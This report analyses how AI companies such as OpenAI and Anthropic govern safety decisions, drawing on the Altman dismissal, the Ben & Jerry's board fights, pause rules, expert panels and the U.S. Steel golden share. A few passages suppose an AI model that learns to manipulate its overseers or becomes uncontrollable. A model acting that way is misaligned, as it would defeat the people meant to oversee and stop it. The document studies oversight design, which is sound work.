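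The foundation also has a financial interest, because it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The directors have a duty not to consider such a gain in a safety decision, but it would be difficult to prove that they had considered it.

Enforcement within OpenAI has a similar weakness. If the company ignored the committee's approval right, the foundation would be the natural party to enforce the contract, but its board would have to decide whether to sue a company whose board has mostly the same members. If that vote tied, the foundation would not sue, and the attorneys general would be the main outside check.

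The committee may also lack the staff to challenge the company's judgment. Its members work part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had employees dedicated to overseeing the company. When asked in court whether the foundation had staff for AI safety research, Taylor said the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

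A committee that hears about a danger only when a model is ready for release cannot vote on risks that arise during training and testing. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity with the test by 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

Christiano's expertise may help the committee ask better questions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Adding directors who served only on the foundation's board would also reduce divided loyalty. It would make disagreements between the two boards more likely, but the foundation could win them by replacing the company's directors, as long as a majority of the foundation's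 board served only there.

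## Case histories: when mission guardians used their power

OpenAI's safety committee can order a halt to a release, but it is not publicly known to have used that power against serious resistance. Two earlier cases give a better idea of what might happen if it did. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. In July 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, moved to end sales in Israeli settlements against the wishes of its owner, Unilever.

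Both groups were mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees who can put a company's stated mission above investors' returns and whom investors cannot ordinarily remove. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) say they know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission. The third is Anthropic.

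### OpenAI: a majority that could not hold

Departures in 2023 had shrunk OpenAI's board from nine directors to six, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Three of the remaining directors were founders: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

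Sutskever gave the independent directors the fourth vote they needed to dismiss Altman. If he had sided with the other founders, the vote would have tied and Altman would have kept his job. One person told Bloomberg that the four had been discussing Altman's removal since earlier that autumn (BNN Bloomberg, 2023).

The table follows Fried and Reiter's chronology, except for the date of the vote, which comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

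| November 2023 | What the board did | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| 16th | Voted to dismiss Altman | |
| 17th | Told Altman at noon and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive | Brockman resigned |
| 19th | Replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch | Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there |
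| 20th | | About 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft |
| 22nd | Agreed to reinstate Altman | |

Microsoft held 49 percent of OpenAI's commercial subsidiary but had no vote on the non-profit's board, and it learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes beforehand. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft said it remained committed to Murati and her team. Privately, Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors pressed the board to take Altman back.

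Microsoft's job offer to Altman and Brockman probably mattered more than this lobbying. The company already supplied computing power to OpenAI, so employees who followed Altman could expect to continue much the same work. Without the offer, 700 people would have had to find new jobs separately, and their threat to leave would have been less believable.

Murati and Sutskever both signed the employees' letter. A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI*, says Sutskever's change of mind split the board three to three, but Altman and Brockman had already left the board. The other three directors could still outvote Sutskever three to one. They gave in because the company they controlled was about to lose nearly all its staff.

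The directors had also done little to win the staff over. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, they were reluctant to explain the dismissal, and the executive team threatened to quit unless they explained it or resigned within 30 minutes. The LessWrong commentary argues that the four should have called a meeting of all six directors and let Altman and Brockman respond before the vote. That would have looked fairer but would also have given Altman time to rally investors and employees.

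Altman returned as chief executive under the settlement but did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo, who kept his seat on the board. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

### How far safety was the issue

When the board announced Altman's dismissal, it said he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The statement did not mention a dangerous model. After resigning, Toner wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Robison, 2023).

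More detailed reasons came out later. Fried and Reiter cite press reports that the directors had not known about ChatGPT's release until it happened, and that Altman had clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He said he did not benefit from it.

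Former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune (2026). In May a jury ruled against Elon Musk in his lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. That verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, because Musk's lawsuit was not about the dismissal.

Some evidence suggests that safety concerns motivated the directors. When an executive told them that their duty could not be to let the company die, one director reportedly replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Fried and Reiter infer that safety was at least part of the motive, though they accept that the directors may simply have disliked Altman.

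Safety probably mattered indirectly, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot judge whether the company's products are safe. But no public evidence suggests that the directors were voting on whether to release or withdraw a model. The case is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to remove a popular chief executive than of whether a board could delay a release, since employees who would resign over Altman's dismissal might tolerate another month of testing.

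### Ben & Jerry's: two authorities over one licence

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it became the only shareholder but agreed to give up some control. Unilever filled two of the 11 seats on the company's new board, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected their own successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could remove one of them.

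The agreement gave the board "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and let it block trademark licences that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and had primary responsibility for finance, operations and anything the agreement did not give to the board.

Many decisions fell under both headings. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. This was an operational matter, but the board objected that the closure would devastate the local economy. According to the board, Unilever backed down. For about two decades the two sides settled such disputes in private, although the directors sometimes considered suing.

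The public break came over Avi Zinger, who had held the licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s and also sold it beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements there. But Israeli law does not let a company refuse sales on the basis of location, so Zinger could not easily stop selling in the settlements alone. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

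The chief executive added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board had not agreed to this and told NBC the statement did not reflect its position. Unilever then published its own statement welcoming the promise, so customers heard two policies from one company on the same day.

The default outcome favoured the board, because the licence would lapse unless Ben & Jerry's agreed to renew it. Unilever could not outvote the independent directors, but it bypassed them. In June 2022, it settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed areas under Hebrew and Arabic names, so he no longer needed a renewal. The board sued in July, after the deal had closed.

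The board's veto was therefore weaker than it looked. An AI safety committee that could block a release would have the same problem if management could transfer the model to another company to release. OpenAI's foundation has some protection against this, because the company needs the foundation's approval to sell material assets.

### A settlement that led to another deadlock

Unilever and the board settled in December 2022, but the terms again gave both sides a say over the same decision. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups with Unilever's consent, which Unilever could not unreasonably withhold.

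Mittal chose two organisations that supported a boycott of Israel, and Unilever rejected them. In March 2024 an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. The ruling settled that dispute but did not give anyone the final choice of recipients. Mittal then proposed two more organisations that supported the boycott, and Unilever rejected those too. In November 2024 the board filed a second lawsuit, which also accused Unilever of blocking the board's public statements.

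The board's stalemate ended after Ben & Jerry's changed owners, though the court dispute continued. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025, keeping a 19.9 percent stake. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the two company appointees. Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would then choose the other independent directors.

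The former directors asked the court to let them challenge these changes. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the brand had funded, joined the lawsuit after Magnum stopped paying it. Magnum told Marrow that it was committed to funding the foundation and that its changes complied with the merger agreement.

In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Magnum welcomed the ruling (Mishra, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*, 2026). Co-founder Ben Cohen said the dispute was about whether the company would still "take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). In September, more than five years after the announcement about Zinger's licence, Magnum accused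 Mittal of abusive behaviour and of fostering a toxic culture (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

### The argument for an investor override

Fried and Reiter see the same failure in both cases. They argue that guardians choose their own successors and do not answer to the investors who supply the money. A company also cannot easily reward guardians for doing their job well, because a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure. Critics usually worry that guardians will give in to commercial pressure and do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much.

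Guardians who overreach can both harm investors and set back their own mission. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk". Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales in the settlements, but Zinger ended up with a permanent right to sell there. OpenAI's directors wanted to remove Altman, but he stayed while most of them left. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the most safety-minded researchers, later left and started competing companies.

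Fried and Reiter conclude that investors take less risk if a supermajority of them can dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic's original design allowed. They call this override a "kill switch", and Fried and Reiter expect any company that installs guardians in future to include one. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

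### How well the two cases support it

Three companies are too few to show how often guardians fail. Fried and Reiter have good reasons for leaving out some others. Self-appointed trustees and directors also control the chocolate maker Hershey and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, but they usually want what investors want because the bodies they run depend on the companies' profits. Patagonia and Bosch have no outside investors. The small sample also makes failures more visible than successes. Ben & Jerry's board worked for about 20 years without an open conflict, and a guardian who quietly talks managers out of a bad idea leaves little evidence.

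It is also hard to tell how much harm the guardians caused. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, but it had also published disappointing results. Its chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022. A Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite connects his retirement with the "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy a drugmaker's consumer business, and with the arrival of an activist investor. At OpenAI, the investors kept their stakes. Sutskever and Murati might have left eventually anyway, and it is uncertain whether their departures made AI more dangerous overall.

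*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws almost the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's, that the guardians had too little power. It argues that the two-level structure left the social mission exposed to a parent company nobody could restrain, and that the guardians could not stop Unilever from giving away the rights they were supposed to protect.

The facts fit both accounts, because Ben & Jerry's board had enough power to start the conflict but not to win it. A clearer division of authority might have helped there, but it would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the board had full legal control of the subsidiary and still had to back down.

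### Whether an override would have helped

A shareholder override would have made little sense at Ben & Jerry's, because Unilever was the only shareholder. It would have let Unilever dismiss the independent directors whenever they disagreed with it, making Unilever's promise to protect the mission almost worthless. Magnum achieved much the same result by changing the bylaws. A written override might have spared Magnum the legal challenge, but only by giving the directors less protection from the start.

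At OpenAI, an override might have let investors remove the board without staff threatening to quit en masse, but it probably would not have been faster. Staff and Microsoft forced the board to reverse its decision in five days, while organising a shareholder vote can take weeks. Investors had no legal power to remove the directors, yet the directors still gave in to combined pressure from investors and employees. This suggests that investors may need an override less than Fried and Reiter think.

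The main drawback of an override is that guardians who fear dismissal may never act. Fried and Reiter accept this, but expect investors not to use it when humanity is really at risk, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention. That restraint would work best if everyone agreed about the danger, but release decisions are more likely to involve a disputed chance of harm.

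In the earlier example, a model had a 10 percent chance of causing severe harm, and a harmful release would be 50 times as bad for the world as a needless delay. The guardians should pause. But if investors bore all the losses from a delay and only a tenth of those from a harmful release, the release would be only five times as bad for them as a needless delay. They would prefer to release the model unless the chance of harm was above about 17 percent. They could therefore sincerely think the pause unreasonable and dismiss the guardians for it, even though it was right for the public.

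A high threshold, such as the 85 percent vote in Anthropic's 2025 charter, reduces this danger but also gives investors less of the protection that Fried and Reiter want for them.

The paper mainly advises investors. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether society is better off with fully protected guardians at OpenAI. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much good, because less careful competitors would take up any profitable project the guardians stopped. People outside the company, who might be harmed without sharing the profits, have less reason than investors to want an override.

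### Why protections may wear away

The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) predicts that guardians will do too little. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a company avoids a profitable activity because it pollutes. A bidder that plans to start polluting offers shareholders a higher price for their shares. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will hardly affect whether the bid succeeds, so even those who dislike pollution may sell. Directors who want to avoid a takeover may therefore start polluting before a bidder can.

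The usual remedy is to give shareholders less power, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this overlooks employees and suppliers with large stakes in the company's future profits, whom it calls "superstakeholders". AI companies are unusually dependent on them because skilled researchers and computing power are scarce. At OpenAI in 2023, employees and Microsoft, an investor and supplier, brought Altman back even though none of them had a vote on the board.

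This explains the OpenAI board's defeat better than an account based on shareholders' votes would, but it doesn't explain as well why the board acted. Ben & Jerry's directors also became more confrontational after two decades, the reverse of drift, though they controlled a brand's public positions and not the careers of hundreds of researchers with shares. Guardians may become bolder or more timid depending on who they are and how much the people around them stand to lose.

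If the Harvard analysis is right, an investor override addresses the smaller problem. Guardians would already face pressure from employees and suppliers, and an override would add pressure from shareholders. Reducing the staff's financial interest in any particular release, or winning their support before a dispute, would be more useful.

### The case for public regulation

Within weeks of Altman's return, Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor of corporate governance, argued in an article that company governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". According to the article, which Board Agenda summarised in December 2023, if an AI system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a careful board to switch it off.

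Tallarita still thought better governance could help in the meantime. He argued that a company serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives, and that its directors need reasons to pursue that purpose, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions, as well as independence. He thought the best hope for private governance was to make safety profitable, but knew of no design that reliably prevented drift.

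He also wanted boards with more "cognitive distance", meaning directors who see the risks differently from the people building the technology. He suggested the board that dismissed Altman may have had too many AI experts, and the business people who replaced them might not have enough distance either. This complicates the case for filling Anthropic's trust with AI specialists.

The events at OpenAI support his main argument in one important way. The employees' threat worked because Microsoft could hire them and continue similar work. If a regulator had ordered every developer to delay a dangerous kind of model, moving to Microsoft would not have avoided the order. A rule binding every developer would also weaken the argument that a cautious company only loses its market to a less careful one.

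Fried and Reiter note that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology moving as fast as AI, and that the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI may lack the will, money or political influence to enforce its mission. Safety regulation also might not have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, because their complaint was that they could not trust their chief executive, and a regulator that relied on him for information might have had the same problem.

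## Proposed designs: pause rules, expert panels and state-held shares

A company can decide in advance what happens while its board disagrees and who resolves the disagreement. Researchers have proposed such rules for dangerous AI projects, and companies in other industries already use similar ones in joint ventures and takeovers. AI companies have adopted few of them.

### Pause rules

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes emergency stop rules for a scenario in which the United States government has taken direct control of AGI development. Any technical employee who suspects an extreme and imminent risk could order an immediate halt to a training run, and only one other person, a senior colleague on a rota, would be needed to carry out the order. That colleague would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate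 people.

Longer pauses would need more senior approval. The employee might have an hour to send a written justification to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the project's board and a senior government official would hear of it within several more hours. The board would then decide whether to resume training or extend the pause.

Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the board approve minor, reversible decisions by a simple majority and potentially irreversible ones by a supermajority. The potentially irreversible decisions include resuming training after a pause and deploying a newly trained model inside the project.

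Letting junior staff stop work is a practice borrowed from other industries. At Toyota, anyone on a production line who suspects a fault can pull a cable that stops the line. Car workers know what a faulty part looks like, but Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model before training it. Pauses could therefore be frequent and long.

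No AI company is publicly known to give all its technical staff this power. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for certain research. That delay also starts without a vote, but no vote is needed to end it. A long pause would also be harder for a company to sustain than for a government project, because the project would have no domestic competitors.

### A tied vote after 72 hours

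Suppose an AI company adopts these rules and gives its board 72 hours to consider a halt. An engineer stops a training run, and when the time is up, the six directors split three to three on whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the size of the supermajority, so the table compares two possible supermajorities with a simple majority. The last column assumes that the chief executive wants to resume and has a casting vote like the one in Anthropic's charter.

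| Votes needed to resume | Result of a 3–3 split | Result with a casting vote (4 votes out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Halt continues | Training resumes |
| Two-thirds | Halt continues | Halt continues, because 5 votes are needed |
| Three-quarters | Halt continues | Halt continues, because 6 votes are needed |

On a board of six, a two-thirds majority and a simple majority both require four votes, so the supermajority rule makes no difference to an ordinary tie. The rule is useful because it prevents the chief executive from restarting training with a casting vote.

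The table also assumes that the halt continues until the board ends it. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal is less clear on this point. A halt might lapse when the board fails to extend it if longer pauses need more senior approval, but it should continue if resuming needs a supermajority. Three votes out of six satisfy neither requirement, so a company would have to specify in writing which one prevails. Whether the extra delay is worthwhile depends on the cost threshold explained earlier.

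If the halt continues by default, three directors can prolong it indefinitely without proving that the model is dangerous. They could use this power to bargain over something else, such as the choice of chief executive. Under a three-quarters rule, two directors could do the same.

Even if the board voted to resume, an employee who sided with the minority could halt training again the next morning. Five halts of the full 72 hours would take up half of a 30-day month. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises the risk of sabotage and expects that requiring senior approval after the first hour would reduce it. In another version, staff could only request a pause, and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly. This would protect better against sabotage but might be too slow if a model became dangerous within hours. Experts disagree about whether that could happen.

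A company could instead allow a second halt over the same concern only if the employee had new evidence. Someone outside management would need to judge whether the evidence was new. One possible model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants. When an employee there disputes a technical decision, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the case. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let a representative speak for an employee who wanted to remain anonymous.

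Staff with a right to halt work may use it too often, but they may also use it too rarely, because many own shares and depend on managers for their careers. At OpenAI, such a right would have stopped the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face only if an employee had disagreed with the advice to let it run.

### Experts and arbitrators

When two companies each own half of a joint venture, any disagreement between them can become a deadlock, so their contract often says how to resolve one. The dispute may go first to the two companies' chief executives and then to a mediator. If mediation fails, the contract may let an outsider decide.

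In expert determination, the partners appoint a neutral specialist to answer a narrow question, such as what a factory is worth. The specialist can often answer within weeks, without a formal hearing. The contract usually makes the answer binding, and courts set it aside only on narrow grounds, such as fraud. Arbitration is more like a private trial, in which the arbitrators hear evidence and arguments from both sides. Courts in most countries will enforce their award, but a case can easily take a year.

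An expert could tell a divided board whether a model had exceeded an agreed limit on a test of its ability to help build weapons. This would help less if the directors accepted the test result but disagreed about how much risk the public should bear. Arbitrators can consider broader questions, but their ruling may settle only one round of a dispute, as it did at Ben & Jerry's.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, consider a standing ethics board of outsiders that might be able to veto or delay a release. The board could be a separate legal entity with its powers set out in a contract with the AI company. Schuett et al. also see a risk that the company's own teams will assess dangers less thoroughly if they rely on the board.

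Two earlier boards of this kind failed quickly when tested. Google shut down an advisory council a week after announcing it because people objected to some of its members. Nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. An AI company could reduce arguments about membership by choosing its experts before a dispute. To stop management from bypassing the experts, it would also need a rule against proceeding with a disputed model until they answer.

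### The Microsoft–OpenAI panel

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to let a panel of independent experts decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, a question worth billions of dollars to them. For years, under their contract, Microsoft would have lost commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems that could earn OpenAI's early investors about $100 billion in profit.

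Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Once it did, OpenAI's revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft would end. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 whatever the panel decided.

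A neutral panel made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. But the companies did not name the panel's members or publish its criteria or a clear definition of AGI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out.

The panel could not have broken a tie on OpenAI's board. If the directors had split evenly on whether to declare AGI, the panel would have had no declaration to verify, and Microsoft would have kept its rights. A decision that a model was AGI would also have established the model's capability, but not whether OpenAI could release it safely.

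Microsoft and OpenAI appear to have abolished the panel after six months. In February 2026 they said that the process for determining AGI was unchanged, but on 27 April they amended their agreement. Microsoft (2026) reported that it would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but not an exclusive one. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI did not mention AGI or the panel in its announcement.

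Willison infers from this wording that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it was dropped. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that no independent panel remains. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the full contract is unpublished, but none of the announced terms still depends on a finding of AGI. No public evidence shows that the panel ever made a decision.

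Microsoft and OpenAI could drop the panel as soon as they both found it inconvenient, because nobody else was a party to the contract. A panel that protected the public would need to be harder to drop. For example, a company could put it in its charter and require the consent of a mission guardian, such as Anthropic's trust, to remove it.

### Why a buy-out does not answer a safety question

Many joint-venture contracts include a buy-out clause as a last resort. In one common version, one partner names a price, and the other must either sell its half or buy the first partner's half at that price. The first partner has a reason to name a fair price because it does not know whether it will be buying or selling.

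Suppose two partners disagree about releasing a model. One expects large profits from an early release and values half the company at $5 billion. The other wants several more months of testing and values half at $3 billion. If the first partner names a price of $4 billion, the second will prefer to sell. The partner who wants the release then owns the whole company, although neither has learned anything new about the model's safety.

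The clause favours whoever expects to make more money from the company, and possible harm to the public affects the price only if the owners expect to pay for that harm. A partner that cannot raise the money to buy may have to sell even if its safety concerns are justified. Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake, could hardly take part in such an auction. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to use a buy-out clause to settle disputes over releases.

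### A tie-breaker named in advance

A company could also choose a tie-breaker before any dispute arises. Its charter might create a standby director who could vote only when the board tied on a safety-critical decision. Delaware's rules on unequal votes among directors should allow this. The charter would also need to name a substitute, specify who declares a tie, and set a deadline for the vote.

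Naming a custodian in advance would be less reliable, because a Delaware judge decides whether to appoint one and whom to choose. But the judge might accept a name the shareholders had already agreed on, which would save some time. Neither arrangement appears in public accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI.

The main advantage of a standby director is that the board can choose the person before its members know which of them will need the vote. The difficulty is keeping that person informed, since someone who first heard of a model on the day of the tie would depend on briefings from the two factions. To avoid this, the standby director could observe board meetings without a vote, as Zico Kolter can at OpenAI. They would also need money and access to commission new tests.

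Liability may put good candidates off. Shareholders could sue a standby director over an expensive pause, or over a release that led to huge claims against the company. Like a custodian, a standby director would probably want the company to cover their legal costs. Delaware law lets a charter protect directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones. If the charter did so, requiring the standby director to give written reasons would at least let others judge how carefully they had decided.

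The standby director's independence is also harder to preserve than to establish. Between their appointment and the first tied vote, they might buy shares, take work from a competitor or become friends with the executives. A fixed term, yearly disclosure of financial interests and protection from dismissal by the chief executive would help.

If the directors could guess how the standby director would vote, the faction that expected support would have less reason to compromise and might even prefer a tie. A company could discourage this by approving several standby directors and drawing one at random when a tie occurred. Keeping them all informed would cost more and give more people access to sensitive information.

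### The government's share in U.S. Steel

Governments sometimes hold a "golden share" in a company, which lets them block certain decisions. The United States obtained one in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company for nearly $15 billion in June 2025. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (2025) prohibited the purchase unless the companies signed a national security agreement, and the share was part of that agreement. According to media reports cited by the law firm Cravath, the government cannot sell the share and receives no economic benefit from it.

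U.S. Steel needs the government's written consent to close or idle certain plants, move production or jobs abroad, or reduce the investment Nippon promised, PublicSource reports. It also needs consent to change its name or headquarters, buy competing American businesses, or make certain decisions on trade, labour and sourcing.

Donald Trump or a person he designates exercises these rights while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments exercise them under any other president. The White House said the share belonged to whoever was president, but the wording quoted by PublicSource names Trump personally.

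The share also lets the president appoint a director, whom a company summary reproduced in Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* calls "independent". In November 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, and designated William Kimmitt, the department's under secretary for international trade, to exercise powers attached to the share. Each man keeps his role for as long as he works for the government unless Trump decides otherwise, so Shapiro is not independent of the president, though he may be independent of Nippon.

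The government had already used its position by then. In September U.S. Steel announced it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, then reversed the decision later that month. Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*, reports that Trump used the share to prevent the shutdown. The White House said it intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (Transport Topics, 2025). A veto can therefore work without anyone formally using it, which makes its influence harder for outsiders to trace.

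### What a state veto would do at an AI company

No leading American AI developer is publicly known to have given the government a share with veto rights. If one did, an official could block a dangerous release even if every director supported it. The government would first need some way to make the company agree, as it had with U.S. Steel, whose takeover it could refuse to allow.

A veto can also create a deadlock, because it lets the government stop a decision but not choose an alternative. If U.S. Steel wanted to close a loss-making plant and the government refused, the plant would stay open and keep losing money until one side gave way. The same would happen if the official failed to reply. U.S. Steel's charter voids any act taken without the required consent, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. Under a later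 president, the Treasury and Commerce departments might disagree with each other, and if both have to consent, the company would have to wait.

If a government with a share in an AI company did not respond, it would block whichever action needed its consent, whether releasing a model or withdrawing one, just as a tied board would. The U.S. Steel share is closer to a veto on withdrawals, because it is meant to keep plants running. A government that valued an AI model for defence or economic growth might want similar terms, and could then stop a cautious board from pausing the model.

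A state-held share makes a public official responsible for a decision that affects the public, which is its main advantage over a chief executive's casting vote. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question officials, but an election is a slow and blunt way to respond to one bad decision about a model. People harmed by a release that the government had approved would probably struggle to sue it, because federal law protects many discretionary policy decisions from claims for damages. The U.S. Steel agreement has not been published in full, so outsiders cannot check all the terms the government is supposed to enforce.

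The official who holds the veto may also change while the share remains. The Spokesman-Review reports that Nippon wanted the government's influence to expire after perhaps three or four years, but American officials insisted that it be permanent. If an AI company accepted a permanent veto from a cautious government, a later government that wanted faster releases could inherit it.
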